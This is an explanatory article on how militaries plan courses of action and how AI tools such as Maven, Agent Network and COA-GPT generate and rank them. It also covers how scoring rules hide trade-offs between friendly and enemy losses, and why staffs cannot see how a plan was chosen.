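# Training military officers to understand and question AI-generated courses of action

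## How militaries plan, and where AI tools now propose the plans

A course of action (COA) is one complete option for accomplishing a military mission that specifies who does what, where, when and for what purpose. Before a large unit acts, its staff (the officers who gather information and plan for the commander) usually works out several COAs, tests them and recommends one, and the commander decides. Armed forces are now handing parts of that work to AI software. A COA that such software drafts, scores or ranks is a machine-generated COA. The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends but a person decides.

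Staff officers often cannot find out why AI planning software ranked one option above another, and their schools have to prepare them for that. How hard this is depends on the skills officers already have. They can plan by hand, in a fixed sequence, and explain the result to a commander who asks questions.

### From mission to order

The US Army's planning sequence is the military decision-making process (MDMP). The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps, which a staff generally works through in order and revisits as it learns more.

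Planning begins with receipt of mission, when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff collects maps, earlier orders and current figures on its own units, then estimates how much time it has. As a rule, the commander keeps no more than a third of that time for the headquarters' own planning, because every subordinate unit has to plan as well.

In mission analysis, the second step, the staff works out what the order requires, including implied tasks, and what stands in the way. The commander issues planning guidance and the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result. Much of the staff's reasoning is simple. The Army suggests a three-column drill for turning a fact into advice, and its example starts with a brigade that has 200,000 gallons of fuel. The second column gives the deduction that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24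 hours, and the third gives the recommendation to request 400,000 more gallons and limit the advance in case the fuel comes late.

COA development is the third step. Planners sketch the ground, the enemy and their own forces, then decide which action would directly accomplish the mission. They assign combat units to that action first and work backwards to everything else. They check the allocation against historical rules of thumb: three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, one defender to three attackers for a deliberate defence, and eighteen attackers to one defender for the lead element of a penetration. The U.S. Army concedes that such comparisons are "subjective at best". Ratios do not account for morale or the quality of leaders. Planners record each COA as a sketch and a written statement. The commander can accept, change or reject it, or combine parts of several COAs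 into a new one.

The fourth step, COA analysis, is usually a wargame, in which the staff talks through a COA against a thinking enemy in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. By the Army's planning factors, a moderately trained staff needs 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting position, another 30 to 45 for the first turn and 30 for each turn after that, so three turns of a single COA can take two and a half hours. A staff with three hours in all cannot usefully wargame three COAs. The wargame produces a better plan and a list of decisions that the commander may face during the operation. One sample entry is, roughly, to commit the reserve if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the 1st Battalion is down to 60 per cent of its combat power.

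In COA comparison, the staff rates the remaining COAs in a decision matrix, a grid of criteria such as risk or speed, and recommends one. COA approval is the commander's decision. In the seventh step, the staff turns the approved COA into an order, issues it, and hands the plan over to the people who will run the operation.

The staff and the commander have fairly clear roles throughout planning. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process*, staff members gather information in their own fields, judge how it affects each course of action and use it in their recommendations. The commander gives guidance and makes the decisions that depend on risk or scarce forces, such as committing the reserve.

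Other planning processes follow much the same sequence. For operations that combine several services, the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* describes a process that starts with planning initiation instead of receipt of mission, keeps the same middle steps and adds plan assessment at the end. (The word "operation" has since been dropped from the process's name.) NATO's joint planning doctrine, Allied Joint Publication 5, also goes from mission analysis through developing and comparing COAs to a commander's decision.

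### The five tests of a COA

A course of action (COA) has to pass five tests before planners wargame it, and leaders may reject it on those tests alone. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* sets out the same five tests in the slightly different words the Marine Corps uses.

| Test | U.S. Army | Marine Corps Association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible | Can the unit do it with the resources it has? | Fits the time, space and resources available |
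| Acceptable | Does the gain justify the cost or risk? | Justifies its cost |
| Suitable | Does it solve the problem, legally and ethically? | Achieves both the task and its purpose |
| Distinguishable | Does it differ significantly from the other options? | Is a different option from the rest |
| Complete | Does it cover the critical parts of the problem from start to finish? | Covers every task |

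Feasibility is largely a matter of calculating fuel, distance and time, while acceptability depends on what a particular commander is willing to lose. Distinguishability can be judged only by comparing COAs with each other. A staff that offers three versions of the same frontal attack has effectively given its commander one option, and software that generates ten COAs in a minute could likewise produce ten versions of one plan.

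An officer can apply all five tests to a finished plan without knowing how it was made, so the tests remain usable when a machine produces the plan. However, they only show whether a COA is good enough to consider, not whether it is better than the others.

### Levels of war and the schools that teach them

Militaries sort their planning into three levels. At the tactical level, a unit has a specific task, and planners typically decide questions such as which of two river crossings a brigade should use and which battalion should go first. At the strategic level, governments and their senior commanders decide what a war is for and what to commit to it, such as how much of the country's air force can go to this conflict without leaving another region exposed.

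*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the operational level as the link between strategy and tactics, where headquarters turn strategic aims into coordinated tactical actions. A planner at this level might ask whether to take a port before advancing inland or do both at once with less force for each. Choices at this level interfere with one another. Reinforcing one effort can win a local success but exhaust the force too early, while waiting preserves strength but gives up the initiative.

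Officers learn to plan at these levels in roughly ascending order as they move through the schools that make up professional military education. They start at an academy, or in a university programme or shorter officer course that leads to the same commission. Lieutenants and captains then attend the school of their own branch, such as infantry or artillery, and learn tactical planning. Around the rank of major, selected officers go to a staff college. Air University's *AY26 JC5520 Syllabus*, from the US Air Force's staff college, schedules planning initiation on day 11, mission analysis on day 13, a COA development workshop on day 17 and a briefing of the resulting COAs the day after. War colleges teach lieutenant colonels and colonels. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) is for people who write theatre strategies and campaign plans, at the level of the large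 regional commands and the joint forces under them.

Military staffs often lack planning expertise even before AI tools are introduced. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, observes that many planners in a battalion are young and inexperienced, and that even the two senior officers who should teach them the military decision-making process (MDMP) have probably not led a staff through it much. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse poor planning in major training exercises, where staffs that had practised the process beforehand did better. Hochfellner finds that training for the operational level does not yet systematically build competence in AI.

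### Some terms from machine learning

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into an output, such as a label or a reply. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. Because nobody writes down the rules the finished model follows, even its builders may be unable to explain a particular output.

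A large language model is an AI model trained on text. It writes its output, whether a letter or a course of action (COA), piece by piece, using learned probabilities to choose each piece.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn as many points as possible in a simulated task. No one has to show the model a good plan. It might play through the same simulated battle thousands of times, and each round of training makes the moves that earned points more likely. The formula that awards the points is called the scoring rule, and a plan that scores well under it may not be the plan a commander would want.

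An AI agent is a model, often a large language model, that works through a task in several steps using other software. It can search a database, run a calculation and draft a summary before a person sees anything.

### Maven Smart System and Agent Network

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs the two systems that matter most here. (Readers of its recent papers may also meet "super intelligence", or SI, where they expect "AI". The Trump administration has adopted the term for official documents, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) notes.)

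Maven Smart System is a software platform that the government owns and Palantir develops. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video in 2017, and that Project Maven, from which the platform grew, set out to have models pick out objects of interest for them. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform now brings satellite imagery, radar, flight paths, ship trackers and classified intelligence into one interface. An underlying layer, which Palantir calls the Ontology, links each dataset or model to the real thing it concerns, such as a building or a piece of equipment.

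Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026, the year US forces used it in the war with Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 by September. In March the deputy secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Within the Marine Corps, only certain commands could use it until October 2026, and only over a secret-level network. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that a new licence now covers every command in the service, including the reserves. Ordinary battalion staffs can now have accounts, including the inexperienced planners whom Scott worries about.

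It is harder to tell how much planning Maven does. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists weighing response options among Maven's uses, and modelling and simulation among the areas it is moving into. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives the clearest example of a recommendation, describing a component that proposes the weapons platform and munition for each target. That pairing is only part of a COA. It specifies what would strike each target, but not why the target matters to the mission or what the rest of the force is doing meanwhile. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

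Maven is a platform that can run many different applications. During the war with Iran, data specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, built about 33 applications in two weeks and ran them inside Maven. One of them gave the commander a summary of the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours, Vincent reports. This variety makes courses harder to design, because two officers who have both "used Maven" may have used quite different software.

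Agent Network comes closer to proposing plans itself. The Department of War announced it on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options within seconds. Stanley's office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The agents will recommend COAs, analyse operational data and speed up work that people now coordinate by hand. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department promises rigorous testing and says that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In its announcement, it emphasises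 how fast the options will arrive but does not explain how the agents choose which options to show.

Officers can get machine-generated COAs in two other ways. The first is purpose-built planning software such as Thunderforge. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), written for Thunderforge's developer, Scale AI, foresees the software using agents to test COAs in thousands of simulations overnight. The second is a general-purpose AI model, which an officer can ask for a COA as easily as for a memo. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, according to Stanley.

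Officers outside the United States will encounter these tools too. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, so the alliance already faces the question of how to train people for it.

### Briefing a plan that the staff did not reason out

In the earlier example of the brigade with 200,000 gallons of fuel, the logistics officer can tell the commander why the advance stops where it does, because the officer did the calculation and drew the conclusion from it. If a decision-support system instead proposes the whole COA, including the limit of advance, the officer can still check that the fuel lasts that far, because a feasibility test needs only the plan and some arithmetic.

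The commander then asks harder questions, such as why the staff recommends this COA over the one that crosses further north, which options it dropped, and which assumptions about the enemy underlie the plan. A staff that has spent an afternoon wargaming its own COAs can answer, even if some answers are poor, and the commander can probe for the weak ones. If the staff instead received a ranked list a few minutes ago, it may have only the ranking to offer. Its officers are used to defending their own reasoning, but they now have to brief a plan they did not reason through.

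## How AI tools generate and rank courses of action

A staff that has to brief a machine-generated course of action (COA) can at least find out what kind of software produced it. Planning software generates options and narrows them down. One tool writes three options and lets the commander choose. Another uses a formula to discard several thousand and shows only the one that remains. People could say "the system recommended this" in either case, so the phrase doesn't make clear whether a person or a formula chose the plan.

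Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from research prototypes. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) points out that security rules and commercial secrecy keep most technical details and tests of complete planning systems out of public view. Prototypes whose builders published their formulas and prompts are still a useful guide, since fielded tools probably use the same few methods.

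### Searching thousands of plans with a formula

The easiest method to follow is search: try many plans in a simulation, score each one and keep the best. Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, describe an example from the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their program positions the platoons of a mechanised battalion to stop an enemy advance across Rådmansö, near Norrtälje in central Sweden. They marked 14 places on the map where a fight could happen, which they call boxes, and a plan is an assignment of platoons to boxes. Sixteen distinct platoons allow up to 14^16 assignments, or about two billion billion, so the program can only try a sample. It works like this:

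1. The program starts with 256 assignments that a statistical design spreads across the whole range of possibilities.
2. It plays each one through a simulation. Platoons drive to their boxes, the enemy arrives along set routes, and tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth supply the losses on each side.
3. It makes new assignments out of old ones, using the better-scoring ones more often. About 40 per cent of the time it moves a single platoon, usually to a nearby box. Otherwise it uses a genetic algorithm, which mostly mixes two existing assignments by taking each platoon's box from one or the other.
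4. It simulates each new assignment, adds it to the pool and drops the worst.
5. It stops once 17 rounds in a row have put nothing new among the best 40.

With ten platoons, the program evaluates about 4,500 assignments and takes roughly seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

A single formula scores each plan, and the lowest score wins. The score is the enemy strength left at the end, which could break through, plus 0.2 times the friendly strength lost, minus 0.1 times the enemy strength destroyed. Schubert and colleagues describe these terms as priorities in order: stop breakthroughs, then limit friendly losses, then inflict enemy losses. But enemy strength is either left at the end or destroyed, so the two enemy terms measure the same thing, and Schubert and colleagues merge them in their own simplification. Destroying one unit of enemy strength improves the score by 1.1,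 and losing one unit of friendly strength worsens it by 0.2. The winning plan may therefore sacrifice up to 5.5 units of friendly strength for each extra unit of enemy strength destroyed. That might suit a battalion holding the last position in front of a city, but it would be less suitable for one that has to fight again the next morning.

The simulation also affects the ranking. It leaves out terrain and weather, moves every friendly platoon at 30 kilometres an hour, and keeps the enemy on its set routes however the battle goes. A plan that relies on a marsh to slow the enemy's tanks therefore scores no higher for using the marsh.

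Schubert and colleagues worry that if the system showed only the top plan, leaving the commander to accept or reject it, some commanders would ignore the system altogether. Showing the top ten would not help much, because many of the best plans are nearly identical. Their program therefore groups similar plans and displays the best of each group. In a test with seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a plan that stopped the enemy. Grouping is a sensible way to avoid showing ten versions of one plan, but it adds another formula. The measure of similarity combines the platoons' positions with the plan's score, and the developers decided how similar two plans must be to be grouped together.

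Larger projects search in a similar way. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes a programme at the Pentagon's advanced research agency that looks for surprising COAs in simplified models of combat, with up to 10,000 simulated actors, at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. People cannot review that many plans, so only a few that do best in the simplified models go on to detailed simulators and human reviewers. Reviewers will therefore never see a plan that works only because of a detail the simplified models leave out.

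### Learning a policy from simulated battles

A search algorithm starts from scratch on each problem, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation beforehand, during training. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the current situation and returns the next action.

Waytowich, Hare and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory trained such a policy on a scenario called TigerClaw (*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, 2022). They built the scenario in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, by altering its units to resemble tanks, infantry and aircraft. The friendly force has to cross a dry riverbed, defeat the enemy on the far side and take control of certain ground. The policy earned 10 points for crossing the riverbed and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for retreating across it and 10 for each friendly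 unit destroyed.

Training took about 112,000 simulated battles, run on 35 parallel copies of the game against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and rarely finds a good sequence of moves, so the researchers recorded one human playing the scenario and started the policy near the end of that battle, where it needed only a few good moves. Each time the policy had matched the human's score in at least 50 battles, they moved the starting point back towards the beginning by a fifth of the recording.

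With the recording and an image of the map, the policy lost an average of 2.94 friendly units per battle, close to the human's 2.80. Without the recording, it lost 13.57. Both versions had the same map, opponent and scoring rule, and the version without the recording destroyed slightly more enemy units (15.02 against 13.17). An officer who knows a tool's scoring rule therefore still does not know how the tool will fight, because it may have learned a good or a poor way to earn points.

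The choice between ways of fighting happens during the AI's training, perhaps months before the operation. When a staff runs the trained policy, it produces one action after another. It does not draw up several complete COAs and compare them, so there is no runner-up to show a commander who asks for one.

### COA-GPT, an early language-model planner

In *COA-GPT*, two of the same researchers, Goecks and Waytowich (2024), then replaced the trained policy with a large language model. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to the TigerClaw scenario and had it write the COAs. The model is long out of date, but the paper includes the prompt, the template and the scoring rule, so COA-GPT is a good system to examine in detail in a classroom.

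The user supplies a mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. In the experiment, the mission was to move the force east over several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective called Lion East. The terrain description named four bridges and gave their coordinates. The list gave the type and exact position of every unit on both sides, which is far better intelligence than a real staff would have. One variant of the system also received a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.

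People had therefore done the mission analysis before the model wrote anything. If they get it wrong, the model plans for the wrong problem. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) observe in *MA-Bench* that a judgement missed at that step carries through the rest of the plan.

The model receives the user's inputs along with a fixed set of instructions called the system prompt. These instructions give the model the role of a commander's assistant and require exactly one command for every friendly unit, either to move to a point and attack whatever is in the way or to attack a specific enemy unit. The prompt also includes some doctrine, which the model can use without retraining, an approach Goecks and Waytowich call in-context learning. This doctrine consists of three short notes listing the forms of manoeuvre, the main offensive tasks and the basic defensive ones, which is far less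 than the field manual an officer might expect on hearing that a tool "incorporates doctrine".

The template for the answer begins with an overview, which has to describe the strategy and explain why the COA is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, four of the Army's five tests. The rule that every unit needs a command more or less covers the fifth, completeness. The overview is followed by a name for the COA and then the command for each unit. Because a language model writes its output in order, it states that the plan is feasible before it has assigned a task to any unit, whereas a human staff would normally work out the tasks first. The model's justification therefore cannot be the result of checking the finished orders. In the experiment, the prompt also asked for a single COA, so the model had to explain how its plan differed from alternatives it had not written.

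In COA-GPT's intended workflow, people make the final selection. The model offers several courses of action, the user picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the commander approves the result. COA-GPT simulates the plan and computes its score only after this approval, so the score does not affect which plan is selected. However, people choose only from the plans the model writes, so most of the narrowing happens during writing, and there is no record of the plans it might have written instead.

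For the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich fixed the human feedback in advance so that every COA received the same two comments. The first told the model to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send only the scout to the northernmost bridge, split the rest of the force (apart from the aviation) into two groups, and send them towards the two enemy artillery units. This made the comparison fair, but the comments already contained a large part of a plan. An improvement after the second comment therefore shows that the model could follow good tactical instructions, but not how well an ordinary staff would spot what was wrong with a particular COA.

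Goecks and Waytowich generated five COAs for each variant of the system and simulated each one ten times, for 50 runs per variant. The game is mostly deterministic, and they attribute the spread in the results to differences between the COAs, so the effective sample size is closer to five than to 50. The simple opponent moved to fixed positions at the main crossings, opened fire when someone came within range, and flew one aircraft on a fixed patrol.

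The text-only version of COA-GPT outscored all the earlier AI methods on average even without feedback, and feedback raised the scores further. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score, although the expert had the advantage of directing units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. COA-GPT issued one command per unit at the start and could not change it.

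COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest, plausibly, that this may be because units receive only a single opening command and cannot pull back if they run into trouble. The human expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units, yet COA-GPT's score was almost equal. Under the published scoring rule, COA-GPT could have made up the difference only through bridge crossings (less any retreats). An officer told only that COA-GPT scored "within 3.4 per cent of a human expert" would not know that it lost more friendly units and destroyed fewer enemy ones.

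COA-GPT's main advantage was speed of preparation. The reinforcement-learning policy needed 112,000 simulated battles before it could play this one scenario, and the researchers expected it to need retraining for new forces or terrain. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds, not counting the extensive training OpenAI had already given GPT-4, and a user could describe a different force in the next prompt. However, the experiment did not test that flexibility, because every plan was for TigerClaw.

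DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a US military news release from July 2026, describes the use of a newer version of COA-GPT in a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. Leaders can now direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap components in and out without rebuilding the system. What officers learn about the 2024 version may therefore not apply to the version they use. The laboratory plans to study how such tools change the work of a planning staff and which new mental skills planners need, so it cannot yet tell the schools which skills to teach.

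### Agents that draft, test and compare

Since 2024, developers have increasingly built language models into larger systems that give them access to live data and other software. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, drawing on a *Wired* report, describes demonstrations of Palantir's software. An analyst sees an alert about unusual enemy activity and asks a chatbot what unit it might be. The chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst then asks for COAs and gets several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which the analyst can send to a commander. Once someone picks a plan, the software works out routes and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications. The commander chooses only after the analyst and the chatbot have settled what the enemy unit probably is and which responses are worth considering. The three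 options NDTV names are all ways of attacking, and none involves watching for another day.

Other systems divide the planning between several agents and test the plans before ranking them, whereas COA-GPT ran its simulations after the commander had approved one. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, describes in detail a system that plans attacks on a defended target by bombers and escorting fighters. A Pathfinder agent looks for routes that avoid the air defences and keeps the most promising few. An Analyst agent estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time. A Planner agent turns the routes and estimates into timed orders for every aircraft. Finally, a Validator, which is ordinary code with fixed rules, catches orders that break physical or ammunition limits, including through the sort of arithmetic mistake that language models make,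 and sends any faults back to the Planner for repair.

The software then tests the plan against a simulated defence. A second language model, trained on records of earlier simulated battles, predicts where the most valuable aircraft will go and directs the defenders accordingly. The attacking side must follow its plan exactly. After repeated runs, the software ranks the plans by a Plan Quality Score. The score rewards success and subtracts penalties for aircraft lost, ammunition used and deviation from the planned routes, each with a weight that the designers set. These weights determine how much ammunition counts the same as one lost aircraft.

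In this simulation, plans from the agent system succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the single models, wrote alone. Another of Huang and colleagues' comparisons is more relevant to anyone reading a ranking. They ran plans by a weaker model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, against different opponents on the easier version of the scenario. The plans succeeded 67 per cent of the time when a general-purpose language model, GLM-5, ran the defence, and 4 per cent of the time against the specially trained defender. A staff could receive either figure as the plan's "probability of success", and would learn very little from it without knowing which opponent was used.

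In such a pipeline, software narrows the options in several places. The Pathfinder drops routes before later agents can consider them, the Planner selects one way to use the remaining routes, and the Plan Quality Score ranks the resulting plans. If a commander asks why no plan approaches from the north, the reason may be that the Pathfinder dropped the northern routes, which the final scores will not show.

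Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, published a small test system that makes the last step unusually plain. Five agents, one each for manoeuvre, intelligence, cyber, supply and protection, propose a COA. Enemy agents produce four responses to every proposal. An adjudicator scores the proposals, adds countermeasures to the best two, and picks the highest score among the originals and the revised versions. "Adjudicator" suggests a judge who hears arguments, but the choice is a weighted sum:

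- 0.45 times the plan's quality,
- plus 0.25 times its fit with doctrine,
- plus 0.10 times its difference from the other proposals,
- minus 0.20 times the pressure from the strongest enemy response.

Quality is itself calculated with another formula, which weights effectiveness at 0.5, cost at 0.3 and risk at 0.2. An officer who sees only the adjudicator's four weights would still not know how heavily cost counts.

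The scenarios are synthetic and the agents pick actions more or less at random, with no language model involved, so the results don't measure how good real tools are. They do show how much depends on the settings. In a separate test with fixed friendly plans, the friendly side won 92 per cent of simplified wargames when the software tried one enemy response, and 82 per cent when it tried eight and used the best one for the enemy. Somebody has to decide how many responses the software tries, and a busy staff may not know that the setting exists.

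Vidra and colleagues also report a bug that any course on these tools should cover. Their software let the user frame a scenario in different ways. It saved the framing with the other data but never used it, so changing the framing had no effect on the plans. A test of the plans' sensitivity to framing gave a result of exactly zero, which someone could easily have mistaken for robustness. An officer who enters the commander's intent and sees it displayed on the screen cannot assume that it affected the ranking.

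Current programmes are going further in this direction. Tadross and Jonker say Scale AI intends its Thunderforge planning agents to be specialists that use different tools and methods of reasoning, but they describe only a design and report no results. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) asks developers for software that adapts tactics to live sensor data and gives commanders a portfolio of very different strategies instead of one optimised answer. The portfolio would leave more of the choice to the commander. It would also make the developers' definition of "different" more important, as in the Swedish program, because that definition determines which plans it includes.

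### How a scoring rule prices a friendly loss

COA-GPT's scoring rule gives a plan 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for a retreat over a bridge. Suppose a tool used this rule to rank two plans with the invented outcomes below, in which nobody retreats.

| | Bridge crossings | Enemy units destroyed | Friendly units lost | Score if a loss costs 10 | Score if a loss costs 12 | Score if a loss costs 20 |
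| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 14 | 15 | 8 | 210 | 194 | 130 |
| Plan B | 12 | 11 | 3 | 200 | 194 | 170 |

Under the published rule, Plan A scores 210 and Plan B scores 200, so the tool would rank Plan A first. If each friendly loss subtracted 20 points instead, Plan B would lead by 170 to 130, with no change to either plan or the simulation.

Plan A makes two more crossings and destroys four more enemy units than Plan B, which earns it 60 extra points, but it also loses five more friendly units. Plan A therefore ranks higher only if the penalty for each friendly unit lost is less than 12 points (60 ÷ 5). Above that, Plan B ranks higher.

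TigerClaw has 16 friendly units. Plan A loses eight of them and Plan B loses three. Many commanders would want to consider that difference carefully, and some would accept the heavier losses if crossing the river quickly mattered enough. A ranked list hides this tradeoff from them. The developer decided how much friendly losses would count by setting their weight at 10, before the staff had seen any plan and possibly before anyone knew there would be a mission.

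The weight of 10 is not necessarily wrong. Every commander who orders an attack accepts some losses for some gain, and a formula that compares plans has to put the two on one scale. But the losses acceptable for a given gain depend on the commander and the mission, and a fixed weight applies the same trade-off every time. A human staff can plan more cautiously if the commander tells them to preserve the force for the next phase, but the formula will keep using 10 until someone changes it.

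Published scoring rules differ widely in how they weigh friendly losses against enemy losses. In COA-GPT's rule, one friendly loss cancels one enemy loss, while in the formula of Schubert and colleagues, losing five and a half units of friendly strength cancels the loss of one unit of enemy strength. The missions and units of measurement differ, but an officer moving from COA-GPT to the other tool would get no warning that friendly losses now count for much less relative to enemy losses.

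A scoring rule's omissions can matter as much as its weights. The mission in the COA-GPT experiment ended with seizing Lion East, but the published rule awards no points for doing so. It counts crossings and destroyed units, which usually accompany success but are not the same as success. It also treats losing a scout and losing a tank unit as equal. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tests language models on military decisions, warns that optimising only for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare, in which armies wore each other down and mistook such counts for progress.

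The effect of a scoring rule depends on when the software applies it. COA-GPT scored plans after the commander had approved them, so a poor weight could make a plan look better than it was but could not cause COA-GPT to propose it. The reinforcement-learning policy trained on nearly the same points, so the penalty for a friendly loss helped shape its whole way of fighting. Changing that penalty from 10 to 20 after training would change the policy's reported score, but not its behaviour unless it was trained again.

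If a search program or an agent pipeline keeps its simulation results, a technician could change the weight and rank the same plans again in moments, though plans already eliminated under the old weight would still be missing. This isn't possible with a language model that ranks plans directly. If an officer pastes Plan A and Plan B into a chatbot and asks which is better, the answer will still involve a tradeoff between five friendly units and a faster crossing with four more enemy units destroyed, but there is no weight of 10 to find and change.

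## Why staffs cannot see how a plan was chosen, and what explanations reveal

A search program may rank plans by a formula that the staff never sees, and a chatbot has no such formula. Either way, users cannot find out why the tool produced or preferred a given plan, a problem known as opacity.

Calling all AI a black box blurs that difference. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, survey military uses of the technology and argue that an objection to one type of system often fails against another, so critics should name the system they mean. An objection can also apply to one part of a tool but not another. In the Chinese air-attack planner described earlier, a programmer can read exactly why the Validator rejected an order, because the Validator is ordinary code, but nobody can read off why the language model wrote the order that way.

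### Where the opacity comes from, and who could remove it

The numbers a model learns in training are the hardest source of opacity to remove. Engineers call these numbers weights, but they are not the weights in a scoring rule. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with ordinary software, where a programmer put in every line a video-game character speaks. No single number among a language model's billions stands for "avoid the marsh" or "guard the supply route".

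Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside models, have narrowed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift. For now, all an army can do is favor tools that leave less of the choice of plan to a learned model.

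Hidden scoring rules and prompts are easier to disclose, because somebody wrote them down. The COA-GPT paper publishes its own. The supplier of a fielded tool could show them to users, and a procurement office could require this in the contract. Prompts deserve as much attention as scoring formulas. If a tool's fixed instructions include a preference for speed, every plan will reflect it, and the officer who typed in the mission will have no reason to suspect it.

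Officers could easily confuse the data a language model was trained on with the data it is given when it writes a plan. The training data contains more text than anyone could read, and even a developer with a complete list of it could rarely tell which documents led to a given sentence in the plan. Many tools also search a library of orders and reports and add what they find to the prompt. Whoever runs the tool can log and display those passages. A planner who sees the log may notice that the route depends on a bridge report from last week, which the plan alone would not show.

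Governments and companies keep other details secret, and some of this secrecy is sensible. An enemy who knew a planning tool's scoring rule would know what its plans would sacrifice to save a tank. But secrecy makes teaching awkward, because an instructor may know how a tool ranks plans and not be allowed to tell the allied officers in the class.

Commercial secrecy also covers the chain of thought, the text that many current models write before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of it, as a safety measure. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons for such caution: rivals could train their own models on the raw text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. They would give governments and accredited researchers access to the raw text. That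 would help a defence ministry decide whether to buy a model, but it would do little to help a captain reading the model's plan.

Agents make it harder to see how a plan was chosen because they pass on results without the reasons for them. The company that assembles a chain of agents could log every step, including the one where an early agent dropped the northern routes, but someone would still have to read the log and make sense of it. Davies and Bearman report that when OpenAI published examples of text its agents had written during an incident, it printed plain-language interpretations alongside. OpenAI presumably added these because readers could not follow the original.

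Even if a tool hid nothing, the number of options would still be a problem. The Swedish program evaluates about 4,500 arrangements of ten platoons, and an officer who spent one minute on each would need 75 hours. No supplier can fix that, but a supplier could let the staff look at twenty rejected plans chosen at random, or ask for the best plan that keeps a company in reserve.

### What a staff can check at each level of war

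Not being able to see how a plan was chosen does less harm when the staff can check the plan by other means, as it often can at the tactical level. A tank company that averages 20 kilometres an hour needs two hours to cover 40 kilometres, and a mortar with a range of seven kilometres cannot support an attack nine kilometres away. The staff can use tables and a map to catch a plan that ignores such limits, but not to settle which of two workable plans is better, since that depends partly on the enemy. It can also send someone to look at a crossing, and may learn within a day whether the plan worked.

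At the operational level, the choice is more likely to depend on an assumption inside a simulation. One example is the earlier question of whether to seize a port before advancing inland or to do both at once. Suppose a force lands with 20 days of supplies, and deliveries over the beaches replace half of what it uses each day. Its stocks shrink by half a day's supply every day, so they last 40 days. If the simulation assumes that the port will be working by day 30, doing both at once looks attractive. If it assumes day 50, the force runs out of supplies ten days before the port opens, and taking the port first looks better.

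The staff can redo this arithmetic in a minute, but it cannot look up how badly the enemy will damage the cranes. The main reason for the ranking may be a repair time that a contractor entered two years ago. Praise for the winning plan's "tempo" in a written rationale would not help the staff find that figure.

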